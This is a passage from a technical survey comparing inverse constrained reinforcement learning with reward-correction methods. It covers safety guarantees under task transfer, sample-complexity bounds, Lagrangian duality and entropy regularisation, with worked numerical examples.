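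In the target task the shortcut still earns 10, but the safe path now earns only 8. The learned penalty lowers the shortcut's value to 8.5, so an agent using it takes the shortcut through the state the expert avoided. An agent that has learned a prohibition still takes the safe path.

A penalty of 3 would have worked in both tasks, but the demonstrations show only that the penalty must be at least 1, not how much larger it should be. Any finite penalty is too small for some target task. Liu and colleagues build this into the example by letting the safe path earn 9 − 2η in the target task. The gap between the paths is then 1 + 2η, which exceeds the penalty of 1 + η whatever η is.

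They describe the difference as one of inductive bias, meaning the assumptions that a learner uses to go beyond its data. ICRL assumes that the expert is following a rule, and it learns a prohibition, which behaves like an infinite penalty. The source demonstrations fit equally well if the expert is only avoiding a toll worth 1.5. In that case, the expert would pay the toll in the target task and get 8.5, while an agent that had learned a prohibition would refuse and get 0.5 less. Assuming a rule is sensible in a safety-critical setting, because an unnecessary detour usually does less harm than a violation, but the data alone do not favor it over the toll explanation.

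### Which functions explain the expert

Yue and colleagues generalize this example. Because many different functions can explain the same expert, they compare the set of all corrections that explain the expert with the set of all costs that do, rather than one learned correction with one learned cost. They follow an approach that other researchers had developed for plain IRL.

Both sets depend on the value of departing from the expert's policy. For any function f of states and actions, let Q_f(s, a) be the expected discounted total of f if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the expert from then on. Let V_f(s) be the expected discounted total if the agent follows the expert from the start. The difference Q_f(s, a) − V_f(s), called the advantage of a, is the amount the agent would gain by departing from the expert's policy once.

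A correction Δr explains the expert if and only if, taking f = r + Δr,

- Q_f(s, a) = V_f(s) for every action that the expert takes;
- Q_f(s, a) ≤ V_f(s) for every action that the expert never takes.

This is the ordinary condition for an optimal policy, applied to the corrected reward. The condition for a cost c has three cases, and it uses the known reward r to tell them apart:

- if the expert takes the action, Q_c(s, a) = V_c(s);
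- if the expert never takes it and its reward advantage is positive, Q_c(s, a) > V_c(s);
- if the expert never takes it and its reward advantage is zero or negative, Q_c(s, a) ≤ V_c(s).

The middle case matters most because it expresses the basic inference of ICRL, that actions the expert doesn't use must break the constraint if they would earn more than the expert's own. Yue and colleagues also connect these actions to the Lagrangian method, since these are the actions that increase the multiplier during training.

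The two-route example, with a hard constraint and the correction on the detour fixed at zero, shows how the sets differ once we add a long road worth 5.

| Route | Known reward | Reward advantage | Corrections that explain the expert | Costs that explain the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 3 | −3 or lower | any positive number |
| Detour (the expert's route) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long road | 5 | −2 | 2 or lower | 0 |

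Both sets discourage the shortcut. But a correction can also penalise the long road heavily, or reward it by up to 2, without changing the expert's behaviour. The cost can neither penalise nor reward the long road. The size of the correction on the shortcut also depends on the source task's rewards, unlike the size of the cost.

The known reward r also affects the two sets differently. As in the theorem of Hugessen and colleagues, knowing r does not narrow the choice of corrections, because the corrections are all the rewards that plain IRL would accept, each with r subtracted. For costs, r determines which unused actions count as violations.

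However, part of this contrast comes from an extra assumption that constraints should be as small as possible. Yue and colleagues define a feasible cost as one under which the expert is optimal. A cost that also forbade the long road would satisfy that definition, since the expert does not use that road, but it would fail the third case. The three cases come from an earlier paper, *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024), which admits only costs that forbid as few state-action pairs as possible. This assumption is separate from the decision to keep cost and reward apart. One could impose a similar rule on corrections, for instance by requiring them to be zero wherever the reward advantage is not positive.

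The three cases also require either a hard constraint or a deterministic expert. This excludes the expert with a limit of one half who takes the shortcut in half of all episodes. That expert uses both routes, so the first case would require the routes to have equal costs, but the shortcut has a cost of 1 and the other route has a cost of 0.

### The safety guarantee for costs

Yue and colleagues' safety result covers state-action pairs that have a positive reward advantage over the source expert in the source task and over the target expert in the target task. If the constraint is hard, any cost function that explains the source expert's behavior keeps the agent away from all of these pairs in the target task.

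The proof starts from the source task, where each of these pairs falls under the middle case and so has a positive cost if estimation errors are small enough. The limit is still zero in the target task, so no admissible policy can use a pair with a positive cost, whatever that task's rewards and dynamics are. In the path example, leaving the safe path for the shortcut gains 1 in the source task and 2 in the target task, so the guarantee applies.

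For corrections, Yue and colleagues instead prove a condition under which they fail. In the source task, a correction makes the forbidden action worse than the expert's by some margin. The agent will violate the constraint in the target task if the change of task improves the forbidden action relative to each alternative, including the expert's action, by more than the margin between them. With the penalty of 1.5 in the path example, the margin between the two paths is 9 − 8.5 = 0.5. The change of task takes 1 off the safe path and leaves the penalised shortcut as it was. The shortcut therefore gains 1 relative to the safe path, twice the margin, and the agent takes it.

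Yue and colleagues also work through an example with a discount factor of 0.7, on a grid two cells wide and five cells high. The agent starts at the bottom left and earns 10 at the top left, but a cell halfway up the left-hand column is forbidden. With a correction of −3 on the forbidden cell, going up from the cell below is worth 1.9, and turning right to go around is worth 2.4. The correction therefore explains why the expert turns right. In the target task, they double the reward to 20 and make movement unreliable in four cells. With the same correction, going up is now worth 6.8 and turning right about 4.0, so the agent walks through the forbidden cell.

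Doubling the reward is enough to produce this result, even without the unreliable movement. Going right would then be worth 4.8, still less than 6.8. That is a little surprising, because doubling every reward does not change what an agent should do if it is unconstrained or under a hard constraint. It matters for an agent with a correction because the correction is itself an amount of reward, and it stays at −3 when the other rewards double.

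The guarantee covers every cost that explains the expert, while the failure theorem covers only corrections that are too small for the new task. A correction of −10 on the forbidden cell would also explain the expert and would still have worked after this change. The theorem also assumes that the agent adds the old correction to the new reward unchanged, instead of solving for a new multiplier as Hugessen and colleagues recommend. Still, a user who has only the source demonstrations cannot tell which corrections are large enough, whereas under a hard constraint any positive cost is enough.

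### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee does not cover a forbidden action that was not tempting in the source task. Suppose the long road is also forbidden. The expert would have avoided it anyway because it earns only 5, so the third case gives it no cost. If the long road earns 12 in the target task, an agent with the learned cost will take it.

This also happens in experiments. In the 2024 paper, Yue and colleagues measured how well the learned constraints matched the true ones on four grids. On two of them, the match levelled off before it was perfect because some forbidden cells made no difference to what the expert did. Scobee and Sastry had seen the same on a simulated grid, where even with 100 demonstrations their method did not detect a ban on moving diagonally up and left, a move that agents had almost no reason to make.

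Corrections cannot detect such a ban either, because the demonstrations contain no evidence about it. A learner could protect itself by forbidding everything the expert did not do, but then it could not use a harmless new road. Yue and colleagues reject that solution because it gives up too much reward.

The guarantee does not hold at all for soft constraints, which allow rare violations and, because of discounting, late ones. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a limit of 0.1, a single violation with a cost of 1 stays within the limit if the agent first waits 22 steps.

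The scale of the learned cost also starts to matter. Yue and colleagues give an example in which visiting a certain cell has a true cost of 1 and the limit is 0.8. (Discounting scales both sides equally here, so it can be ignored.) A learned cost of 0.85 is wrong, but it still exceeds the limit and so rules out the direct path through the cell, as the true cost does. In the target task, an attempt to enter the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The expected true cost of the direct path is then 0.9, which is still above the limit, but the expected learned cost is 0.765, so the agent takes the path.

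The example works as described only if the agent cannot randomise. If it can, the best policy in the source task is to take the direct path in 80% of episodes, which uses up the limit exactly. A learner that estimates the cost at 0.85 would take that path in about 94% of episodes, breaking the constraint even in the source task. Demonstrations from a randomising expert would help, because 80% is the right frequency only if the cost is 1, so the learner could infer the scale of the cost from them. But Yue and colleagues' theory excludes such experts when the constraint is soft.

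Yue and colleagues still prefer costs to corrections in the soft case, because a change in reward directly affects a correction, while their formula for costs contains no reward term. Their poster summarising the paper lists only changes in dynamics as a threat to learned costs, but the paper's appendix adds changes in the expert's policy. That addition weakens the argument somewhat, since a new reward is one of the most likely reasons for an expert to behave differently.

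Yue and colleagues can restore the guarantee for soft constraints with two further assumptions. The dynamics must stay the same, and every policy optimal in the source task must remain optimal in the target task. But under those assumptions, an agent that already had an optimal policy could keep using it, so there would be little reason to transfer the cost.

### The price in data

Yue and colleagues concede that ICRL needs more data than IRC to obtain this protection, and they try to work out how much more. They assume an idealised setting in which the learner can query any state-action pair. Each query returns a next state drawn from the true dynamics and an action the expert would take in the queried state. A fixed set of demonstrations is much less informative, because it does not show what the expert would do in states the expert never visits.

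The learner queries every pair equally often and uses the counts to estimate the dynamics and the expert's policy. It then computes which functions would explain the estimated policy under the estimated dynamics. Its error is the Hausdorff distance between this estimated set and the true one, which is the greatest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. When this distance is small, every function in the true set is close to one in the estimated set, and vice versa.

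Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, R_max the largest possible reward and ε the accuracy required. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the following numbers of queries are enough:

IRC: 4γ²·R_max²·S·A / ((1 − γ)⁴·ε²)

ICRL: γ²·σ²·S·A / ((1 − γ)⁶·ε²)

Here σ is a constant that depends on the largest cost, the largest reward and the smallest non-zero reward advantage. The bound for IRC is four times the corresponding bound for plain IRL, apparently because the known reward and the correction can each be as large as R_max, which doubles the possible size of their sum.

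The main difference between the two bounds is that ICRL's has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)². This factor is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so the data requirement grows steeply as the agent looks further ahead.

The factor comes from having to estimate reward advantages. To describe the set of corrections, the learner can start from any value function under which the expert's actions are best and work backwards to the one-step reward that would produce it, so errors in the estimated dynamics affect only that step. To describe the set of costs, it must first find which unused actions would earn more than the expert's in the long run. A small error in the dynamics can then accumulate over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which makes the resulting error larger by that factor. Because halving an error takes four times as many samples, the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)².

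The constant σ can matter even more. It is roughly proportional to the largest reward times the largest cost, divided by the smallest non-zero advantage. Suppose rewards and costs are at most 1 and γ = 0.9. If the smallest non-zero advantage is 1, the constants make the ICRL bound about 10 times larger than the IRC bound, on top of the factor of 100. If that advantage is 0.1, the constants make the ICRL bound about 1,000 times larger, and the factor of 100 brings the total ratio to about 100,000.

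It makes sense that learning a constraint takes more data when an unused route earns almost as much as the expert's. The learner then needs precise estimates to tell whether the expert avoids that route because it is forbidden or because it is slightly worse. A learner of corrections does not have to make this distinction.

### What the bounds prove

Yue and colleagues conclude that IRC has a lower sample complexity than ICRL. Their theorems do not quite establish this, because both give upper bounds, which show that a certain number of samples is enough but not that fewer would fail. The larger bound for ICRL may mean that the problem is harder, or only that the analysis is looser. To prove the conclusion, someone would have to find a lower bound for ICRL that exceeds the upper bound for IRC.

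Yue and colleagues, whose 2024 paper is the source of the ICRL bound, leave lower bounds to future work. They prove upper bounds for two ways of exploring without a query service. The first method steers the agent towards places where the cost estimate is most uncertain, and its bound depends on 1 − γ in the same way as the bound for uniform queries. The second explores only with policies that might still turn out to be optimal. Its bound is never worse and can be much better when forbidden actions have clearly higher costs than permitted ones, which suggests that the general bound is somewhat looser than necessary. In their grid experiments, the second method was the most sample-efficient of six exploration strategies.

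*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) describes a lower bound of this kind for plain IRL, on the number of queries needed to estimate the set of feasible rewards, and an algorithm that matches it. According to *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), the proof combines two constructions of hard problems. A similar proof might give a lower bound for costs.

The forward problem, in which the learner must find a good policy under a constraint whose costs it can observe, also has matching bounds. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) considers episodes of H steps, with H playing the role of 1/(1 − γ). If the policy may exceed the limit by a small amount, about S·A·H³/ε² samples are enough, the same as for a problem with no constraint. If it may not exceed the limit at all, this rises to about S·A·H⁵/(ε²·m²), where m is the amount by which some policy can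 stay below the limit.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) attributes the increase to small errors in the estimated cost, which can make the best policy look inadmissible and so lose the learner a lot of reward. The learner therefore has to estimate costs more precisely than the target accuracy ε alone would suggest. In the forward problem, satisfying the constraint strictly requires an extra factor of H² in samples, the counterpart of 1/(1 − γ)².

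This makes the extra factor for ICRL more believable, but it is only an analogy, and it fits hard constraints badly. If costs are never negative and the limit is zero, no policy can stay strictly below the limit, so the margin m is zero and the forward bound becomes infinite, even though it is possible to learn to obey a hard constraint.

A second difficulty is that ε is an error in units of reward for IRC but in units of cost for ICRL. Under a hard constraint, the unit of cost is arbitrary. Multiplying every cost by 10 forbids the same actions, but it raises σ² by a factor of 100, which increases the number of samples in the bound. The ratio between the two bounds therefore depends partly on the choice of units.

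The ICRL theorem also asks for more than a hard constraint needs. The safety guarantee uses only whether each cost is positive, whereas the theorem requires the size of each cost to be accurate. A rough calculation suggests that finding which costs are positive is cheaper. Suppose that the expert is deterministic and that the learner makes N queries for each state-action pair. An error bound in the 2024 paper then implies that the estimated reward advantages are off by something on the order of

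R_max / ((1 − γ)²·√N).

Let g be the smallest positive reward advantage. Once the error is well below g, the learner can tell which unused actions would beat the expert's, and further precision does not change the answer. This takes on the order of

S·A·R_max² / ((1 − γ)⁴·g²)

queries in total. The power of 1 − γ is the same as in the bound for IRC, so the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)² has disappeared.

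Neither paper makes this calculation, and it has two weaknesses. The learner needs some idea of g, because an action that earns exactly as much as the expert's can look slightly better by chance. And if g is very small, the learner still needs an enormous number of queries. But the calculation suggests that, for hard constraints, much of the gap between the two bounds comes from requiring accurate costs when a list of forbidden actions would be enough.

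A more direct comparison would be the number of queries each method needs before its policy avoids violations and earns nearly as much as the expert in the source task. Yue and colleagues do not prove bounds on this number, but their training curves come closer to measuring it, and IRC converges sooner on those curves.

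## When a penalised reward does not reproduce the constrained policy

Solving the unconstrained dual of a constrained problem gives the correct optimal value, but it can give the wrong policy, even when the learner knows the true cost and the best multiplier. Yue and colleagues write that solving the dual is an equivalent way to find the optimal constrained policy. On the task that the expert demonstrated, both they and Hugessen and colleagues treat a penalised reward as an adequate substitute for a constraint.

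### Equal values, different policies

Suppose the two-route example limits expected cost to 0.2, and let p be the share of episodes in which the agent takes the shortcut. The expected reward is 7 + 3p and the expected cost is p, so the best policy within the limit has p = 0.2 and an expected reward of 7.6.

With a multiplier λ, the agent instead maximises

7 + (3 − λ)·p + 0.2·λ.

If λ is below 3, the agent should always take the shortcut, and the maximum is 10 − 0.8λ. If λ is above 3, it should never take the shortcut, and the maximum is 7 + 0.2λ. Both expressions fall to 7.6 as λ approaches 3, which is also the value of the constrained problem, so the duality gap is zero. But at λ = 3 the term containing p disappears. Both routes then have a penalised reward of 7, so every value of p is optimal, including the one that takes the shortcut every time and incurs five times the permitted cost.

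*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain et al., 2019) proves the zero-gap theorem that Yue and colleagues cite. Paternain and co-authors call the constrained and penalised problems equivalent in the sense that both trace the same Pareto front, which gives the highest reward possible at each level of cost. In the example, the front is a straight line from a reward of 7 at no cost to a reward of 10 at a cost of 1. Each λ selects the point where reward minus λ times cost is highest. That point is one end of the line unless λ = 3, when all points on the line tie.

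*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that every constrained optimum maximises the penalised reward at the best multiplier, but that other policies may maximise it too. In its example, an agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. It can achieve this by choosing at random between the two moves available at each place.

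We can replace the two requirements with a bonus for each step spent in a region, where a step at the base earns 1. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which is too much. If one bonus is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, every state gives the same reward, so any behaviour is optimal. No pair of bonuses makes the required behaviour the only optimal one.

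In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Szepesvári gives a general reason to expect that a penalised reward will not always reproduce the constrained policy. Every finite unconstrained problem has a deterministic optimal policy. If maximising a penalised reward were enough, every constrained problem would therefore have a deterministic solution, but in many of them a randomised policy is better than every deterministic one. He calls the assumption that a penalised reward is enough the "scalarization fallacy".

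A finite problem with n constraints always has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states, a result Szepesvári cites from Altman's textbook on constrained decision processes. It follows from writing the problem as a linear programme whose unknowns are the entries of the occupancy measure, with one flow equation per state and one inequality per constraint. A corner solution has at most as many non-zero entries as the programme has equations and inequalities. Each state the agent visits needs at least one non-zero entry, for the action it takes there, so at most n are left for additional actions. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* contains the same result for long-run averages, and *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* extends it to problems with infinitely many states.

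With a single constraint, there may be only one state where the penalised reward does not determine the agent's choice. That choice can still matter most, as in the two-route example.

Forbidding randomisation could avoid the problem, and Szepesvári notes that engineers often have good reasons to forbid it, since it is hard to justify a self-driving car that acts at random. But the duality gap is then no longer zero. The best deterministic policy within the limit takes the detour and earns 7, while the dual still has a value of 7.6. Checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is also NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

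The same penalised reward can fit experts who behave differently. In another of Szepesvári's examples, an agent starts on the left or the right and collects reward for only one step. Starting on the right earns 1 and adds 1 to a safety score. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which changes nothing, or move right, which earns 1 but subtracts 1 from the score. The average score must not fall below zero. If 80% of episodes start on the left, the best policy moves right in a quarter of those episodes. If 60% do, it moves right in two thirds of them, because more episodes start on the right and raise the average score. The best multiplier is 1 in both cases, which makes staying and moving equally good under the penalised reward. A learner that recovers this reward exactly therefore still can't tell which of the two experts it observed.

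Limits above zero are not rare. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) argues that hard constraints are inadequate in noisy environments, where an agent can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero.

### Keeping the multiplier moving

Lagrangian algorithms keep moving λ above and below 3 instead of settling there. With the step size of 2 used earlier, λ rises by 1.6 whenever the policy takes the shortcut and falls by 0.4 whenever it takes the detour. Starting from zero, it goes to 1.6, 3.2 and 2.8, and then repeats the cycle 4.4, 4.0, 3.6, 3.2, 2.8. The policy takes the detour at the first four values in the cycle and the shortcut at the last. No single one of these policies is the right one, but over each cycle they take the shortcut one time in five and earn 7.6 on average.

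Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this. If some policy strictly satisfies every constraint and the rewards are bounded, an agent that keeps updating its multipliers while it acts will satisfy the constraints in the long run with probability one. Its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most half the step size times a constant. The guarantee covers the sequence of actions, not the policy at any particular moment, so one cannot stop the algorithm and keep the last policy.

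Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore include the multipliers in the state. During training, the agent learns what to do for every combination of state and multipliers, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. After training, the multipliers continue to change as the agent acts, and each one tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement. When they ran the method on the monitoring task, the agent never spent exactly a third of its time in a region during any one rollout, but it did so on average. In a larger version with four regions, all 100 test runs met the requirements.

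This complicates the comparison with the expert in ICRL. Even when the cost is already correct, a learner that samples only from its latest policy will see the shortcut in either all episodes or none, and will change the cost unnecessarily. Sampling from several successive policies avoids this. Gaurav and colleagues do something similar for a different purpose. When they adjust the constraint, they compare the expert with a weighted mixture of all the policies found so far. They also avoid Lagrangian updates because of the oscillation.

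Szepesvári suggests changing the relative speeds of the policy and multiplier updates. On a problem with one state and two actions, he shows that the policy swings between its extremes if the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, but converges if the multiplier changes faster. He says that nearly all papers that use two speeds make the multiplier the slower one, and that he has not seen a complete analysis of making it the faster one.

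In his essay, Szepesvári discusses the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. He concludes that this is too restrictive for problems with constraints on expected totals, although single-reward methods remain useful inside a loop that keeps adjusting the weights. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, later set out to specify exactly which requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. Whether ICRL reduces to IRL is partly the same question in reverse, because a learner that outputs only a reward cannot fully describe an expert if no reward makes the expert's behaviour uniquely optimal.

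### How entropy regularisation breaks the tie

A bonus for randomness removes the tie. With temperature 1, meaning that the entropy of the policy counts at full weight, the agent takes the shortcut with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(λ − 3)).

This probability falls smoothly from about 95% at λ = 0 towards zero as λ grows. It equals 0.2 when e^(λ − 3) = 4, so λ = 3 + ln 4, or about 4.39. At that multiplier, the penalised reward's only optimal policy is the constrained one. Entropy is strictly concave, so a mixture of two different policies has a larger entropy bonus than the average of their bonuses. If two policies tied for the best, their mixture would therefore beat both, so no tie is possible. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the constrained optimum is easy to recover whenever the penalised problem has a single solution.

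Most work on ICRL therefore avoids the problem unintentionally. Anwar and colleagues include an entropy bonus in their constrained problem, and Liu and colleagues do so throughout their survey.

The repair works less well at low temperatures because the policy becomes more sensitive to small errors in the multiplier. The right multiplier at temperature T is 3 + T·ln 4, which approaches 3 as T shrinks. At temperature 1, a multiplier that is 0.1 too low raises the share of shortcuts from 20% to about 22%. At temperature 0.1, the same error raises it to about 40%.

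Entropy also changes the problem the agent solves. If the map has a third route, a long road worth 5 with no cost, a regularised agent will sometimes take it. At temperature 1, with the shortcut still at 20%, it takes the long road in nearly 10% of episodes and earns an average of 7.41 instead of 7.6. The penalised reward therefore reproduces the regularised constrained policy exactly, but the unregularised one only approximately. This is not a disadvantage if the expert is noisy in the way that maximum-entropy methods assume.

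### Matching the expert's frequencies

Adversarial IRL can recover the mixture even without an entropy bonus, because it uses the expert's behaviour to choose between policies that tie. In the example, let the learner assign a non-negative cost c to the shortcut and none to the detour. The expert's advantage over a policy that takes the shortcut with probability p is

(3 − c)·(0.2 − p).

The reward player tries to maximise the expert's advantage, and the policy player tries to minimise it. If p is above 0.2, the reward player can choose a cost above 3, which makes the policy do worse than the expert. If p is below 0.2, the reward player can choose a cost of zero, and the policy again does worse because it misses out on reward. The expert's advantage is zero for every cost only when p = 0.2, so the policy player does best by matching the expert. The only equilibrium cost is 3.

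Szepesvári explains the same logic with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy has the same expected result. But the only strategy that the opponent can't exploit by changing theirs is to play all three moves equally often too.

An adversarial learner may end up with the right policy but a reward that makes every policy equally good. A new agent trained with that reward on the same task is then not guaranteed to reproduce the expert's behaviour. The adversarial learner also doesn't need the limit of 0.2 as an input, because the expert takes the shortcut in 20% of the demonstrated episodes and the learner matches that frequency.

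In practice, training may not reach this equilibrium. Hugessen and colleagues let the policy adapt between cost updates, and the same arrangement leads to oscillation in Szepesvári's example. However, the entropy bonus in soft actor-critic should keep the policy from switching completely from one route to the other.

Their penalty on the cost of expert data, which suits only hard constraints, would also bias the result. At temperature 1, with the detour's cost at zero, training would converge to a cost of about 3.6 for the shortcut, and the agent would take the shortcut in about 35% of episodes instead of 20%.

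### Hard limits and missing multipliers

A hard constraint never satisfies Slater's condition, because no policy can have a cost below zero. The zero-gap theorem that Yue and colleagues cite therefore does not apply to hard constraints, the case for which they prove their safety guarantee.

Finite problems don't need the condition. The constrained problem is a linear programme in the occupancy measure, so it has the same optimal value as its dual whenever a feasible solution exists and the optimum is finite. A finite multiplier λ that attains the optimum also exists. For each deterministic policy that breaks the constraint, consider the extra reward it earns over the constrained optimum, divided by its cost. There are finitely many such policies, so one of these ratios is the largest. At any positive λ above that ratio, the penalised reward and the hard constraint have the same optimal policies.

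The largest ratio in the two-route example is 3, because the shortcut earns 3 more reward than the detour and has a constraint cost of 1. If that cost were 0.01, the ratio would be 300. So for a hard constraint in a finite problem, the equivalence on an unchanged task holds for policies as well as values, provided the penalty can be large enough.

Continuous actions can break this. Suppose an agent chooses a number a between 0 and 1, with a reward of a, a cost of a² and a limit of zero. The only permitted action is a = 0. With a multiplier λ of at least one half, the agent maximises a − λa², which gives

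a = 1/(2λ), with a penalised reward of 1/(4λ).

As λ grows, the maximum penalised reward approaches zero, which is the value of the constrained problem. The duality gap is therefore zero, but no finite λ attains that value. At λ = 50, the agent still chooses 0.01. The cost is so flat near zero that a small enough violation always gains more reward than it loses in penalty.

A learner that can choose the shape of the cost avoids this difficulty. With a learned cost of 2a, the penalised reward is −a, and the agent chooses exactly zero. Here the simpler method does better than a Lagrangian method that knows the true cost. The learned cost is not a constant multiple of the true one, but under a limit of zero the two forbid the same actions. In general, a learned cost has to rise from the edge of the permitted region at least as steeply as the reward does.

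A small positive limit, like the one Anwar and colleagues use, also restores a finite multiplier. With a limit of 0.01 in this example, the best action is 0.1 and the right multiplier is 5. Reducing the limit to 0.0001 lowers the best action to 0.01 and raises the multiplier to 50.

Entropy regularisation helps with soft constraints, but with a hard constraint it means that no finite λ reproduces the constrained policy, even in the two-route example. Under the formula for p above, the agent takes the shortcut with positive probability at every finite λ. Reducing violations to 1% of episodes requires a λ of about 7.6, and each further tenfold reduction adds about 2.3, so 0.1% requires about 9.9. Raising λ can bring the penalised policy arbitrarily close to the hard-constrained one, but the remaining difference would matter for an agent that makes millions of decisions.

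### Which costs can absorb a multiplier

Theorem 4.1 of Hugessen and colleagues assumes that the class of cost functions is a convex cone. A class of 0/1 classifiers, which assign a cost of 1 to forbidden pairs and 0 to permitted ones, does not meet this assumption, because doubling such a cost or adding two classifiers that forbid the same pair gives values of 2, which are outside the class. The cost 1 − ζ of Anwar and colleagues fails to meet the assumption for the same reason.

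Taking the logarithm of the same kind of classifier gives a class of costs that forms a cone. Let ζ be any function with values in (0, 1], and define the cost as −log ζ, which can take any non-negative value. Multiplying the cost by λ gives −log(ζ^λ), and adding the costs of ζ₁ and ζ₂ gives −log(ζ₁·ζ₂). Both ζ^λ and ζ₁·ζ₂ also have values in (0, 1], so the resulting costs stay in the class. The class excludes only absolute prohibitions, where ζ = 0 and the cost is infinite. A neural network of fixed size may still be unable to represent every function this argument needs.

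The logarithm already appears in the method of Anwar and colleagues. To score a trajectory, they multiply the exponential of its total reward by the product of ζ over its steps. Moving ζ inside the exponential adds log ζ to the reward at each step, which gives the maximum-entropy IRL formula with a reward correction of log ζ. (If the reward has a weight β in the exponent, the correction is log ζ divided by β.) Their likelihood therefore describes a penalised reward, and they impose the constraint only when they solve for a policy, by limiting the expected value of 1 − ζ.

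The two treatments agree if ζ is exactly 0 or 1, but can differ greatly in between. Suppose ζ is 0.5 on the shortcut and 1 on the detour. With the logarithmic penalty, the agent loses only about 0.7 on the shortcut and takes it in 91% of episodes. If 1 − ζ is instead limited to an average of 0.01 per episode, the agent can take the shortcut in at most 2% of episodes. For the logarithmic penalty to give 2%, ζ on the shortcut would have to be about 0.001. The same half-trained classifier can therefore produce a cautious agent under ICRL and a reckless one under IRL.

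With a fixed positive limit, closure under scaling isn't enough, because the scale of the cost already determines how often the agent may take the shortcut. Gaurav and colleagues point out that multiplying a cost and its limit by the same number leaves the constraint unchanged, so they fix the limit in advance and learn only the cost. If they fixed it at 1, an expert who takes the shortcut in 20% of episodes would correspond to a cost of 5 on the shortcut. Doubling that cost to 10 would halve the permitted share to 10%. The scale of a penalty determines how much reward the agent loses each time it takes the shortcut, and one number cannot generally set both this loss and the permitted share.

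### Constraints on whole episodes

Every constraint so far has limited a sum of per-step costs. Liu and colleagues also allow a cost that depends on the whole trajectory and does not split into such a sum, for instance one computed by a Transformer, a neural network that processes entire sequences.

Gaurav and colleagues use the example of a limit of 3 units of energy. A soft constraint applies this limit to the average over all episodes, which is less strict than applying it to each episode. Suppose a trip has two legs, and each leg uses 2 units if driven fast and 1 if driven slowly. Traffic forces the driver to go slowly on the first leg in half of all trips. An expert who may never exceed 3 units drives the second leg fast if the first was slow, and slowly if the first was fast.

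If the learner's state contains only the car's position, nothing in the state explains why the expert drives fast on the second leg half the time. A policy that matches this frequency chooses at random on the second leg. It uses 3 units on average, as the expert does, but in a quarter of trips it drives fast on both legs and uses 4.

Separating the cost from the reward does not help, because a cost that depends only on position cannot express the rule either. The argument for absorbing the multiplier still holds, since expected reward minus λ times expected trajectory cost is linear in the trajectory probabilities, and λ and the cost appear only as a product. The difficulty is that ordinary reinforcement learning needs rewards and costs that depend only on the current state and action.

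Adding the energy used so far to the state solves this. The rule then becomes an ordinary hard constraint against driving fast on the second leg when 2 units have already been used, and either a cost or a reward correction can express it. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) explains that Sootla and co-authors used this kind of state in 2022 and set the reward to minus infinity once the agent exceeds its budget, to satisfy the constraint in virtually every episode. The 2026 paper uses a bounded penalty instead, which is easier to analyse.

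The added state may not be enough on its own. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) reports a grid experiment in which the agent performed well and stayed within its limit only when it had both the added state and a penalty. In a highway simulation, the added state alone made the agent safe but too conservative.

Adding a budget to the state can also make the problem much harder to compute. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses this approach to handle limits that must hold on every possible history, and lets the agent choose how much budget to allocate to each possible next state. Each planning step is then as hard as the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so the algorithm rounds the budgets and computes an approximate answer. These methods all start from a known cost. A learner with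 only demonstrations would also have to work out which quantity to track, such as energy.

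## How the two approaches perform on the task they were trained on

In 2021, Anwar and colleagues compared their constraint learner with a baseline that used a penalised reward. The baseline did just as well on the tasks the demonstrations came from. Other researchers then found weaknesses in the baseline, but in 2024 Hugessen and colleagues reported that an improved version did at least as well as a standard constraint learner.

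### The first comparison

The baseline adapts generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a widely used imitation method. GAIL trains a classifier to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and it rewards the learner for pairs that the classifier takes for the expert's. GAIL makes no use of a known reward, so Anwar and colleagues added one. Their baseline maximises

r(s, a) + log ζ(s, a),

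where the classifier's output ζ is close to 1 for pairs that look like the expert's. The logarithm acts as a reward correction, so ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise the sum with no limit or multiplier. Some papers call this baseline GAIL-Constraint and others call it GACL. The method that Anwar and colleagues proposed, which does use a limit and a multiplier, appears in later comparisons as MECL.

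The comparison covers three tasks. In a grid world, an agent drives around a track and earns a reward of 3 each time it enters a cell marked with a dollar sign. The expert does laps, but an agent that considers only the reward repeatedly moves on and off one marked cell. The other two tasks use simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, which earn reward for covering distance in any direction. Moving backwards is easier for both robots, so the constraint forbids every position more than 3 units behind the start.

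GACL and MECL both reached the expert's level on all three tasks, over 5 training runs on the grid and 10 on each robot. A third method also solved a constrained problem but did much worse. It used a classifier trained only to separate the expert's trajectories from those of an unconstrained agent. Using a constrained solver is evidently not enough if the constraint is poor.

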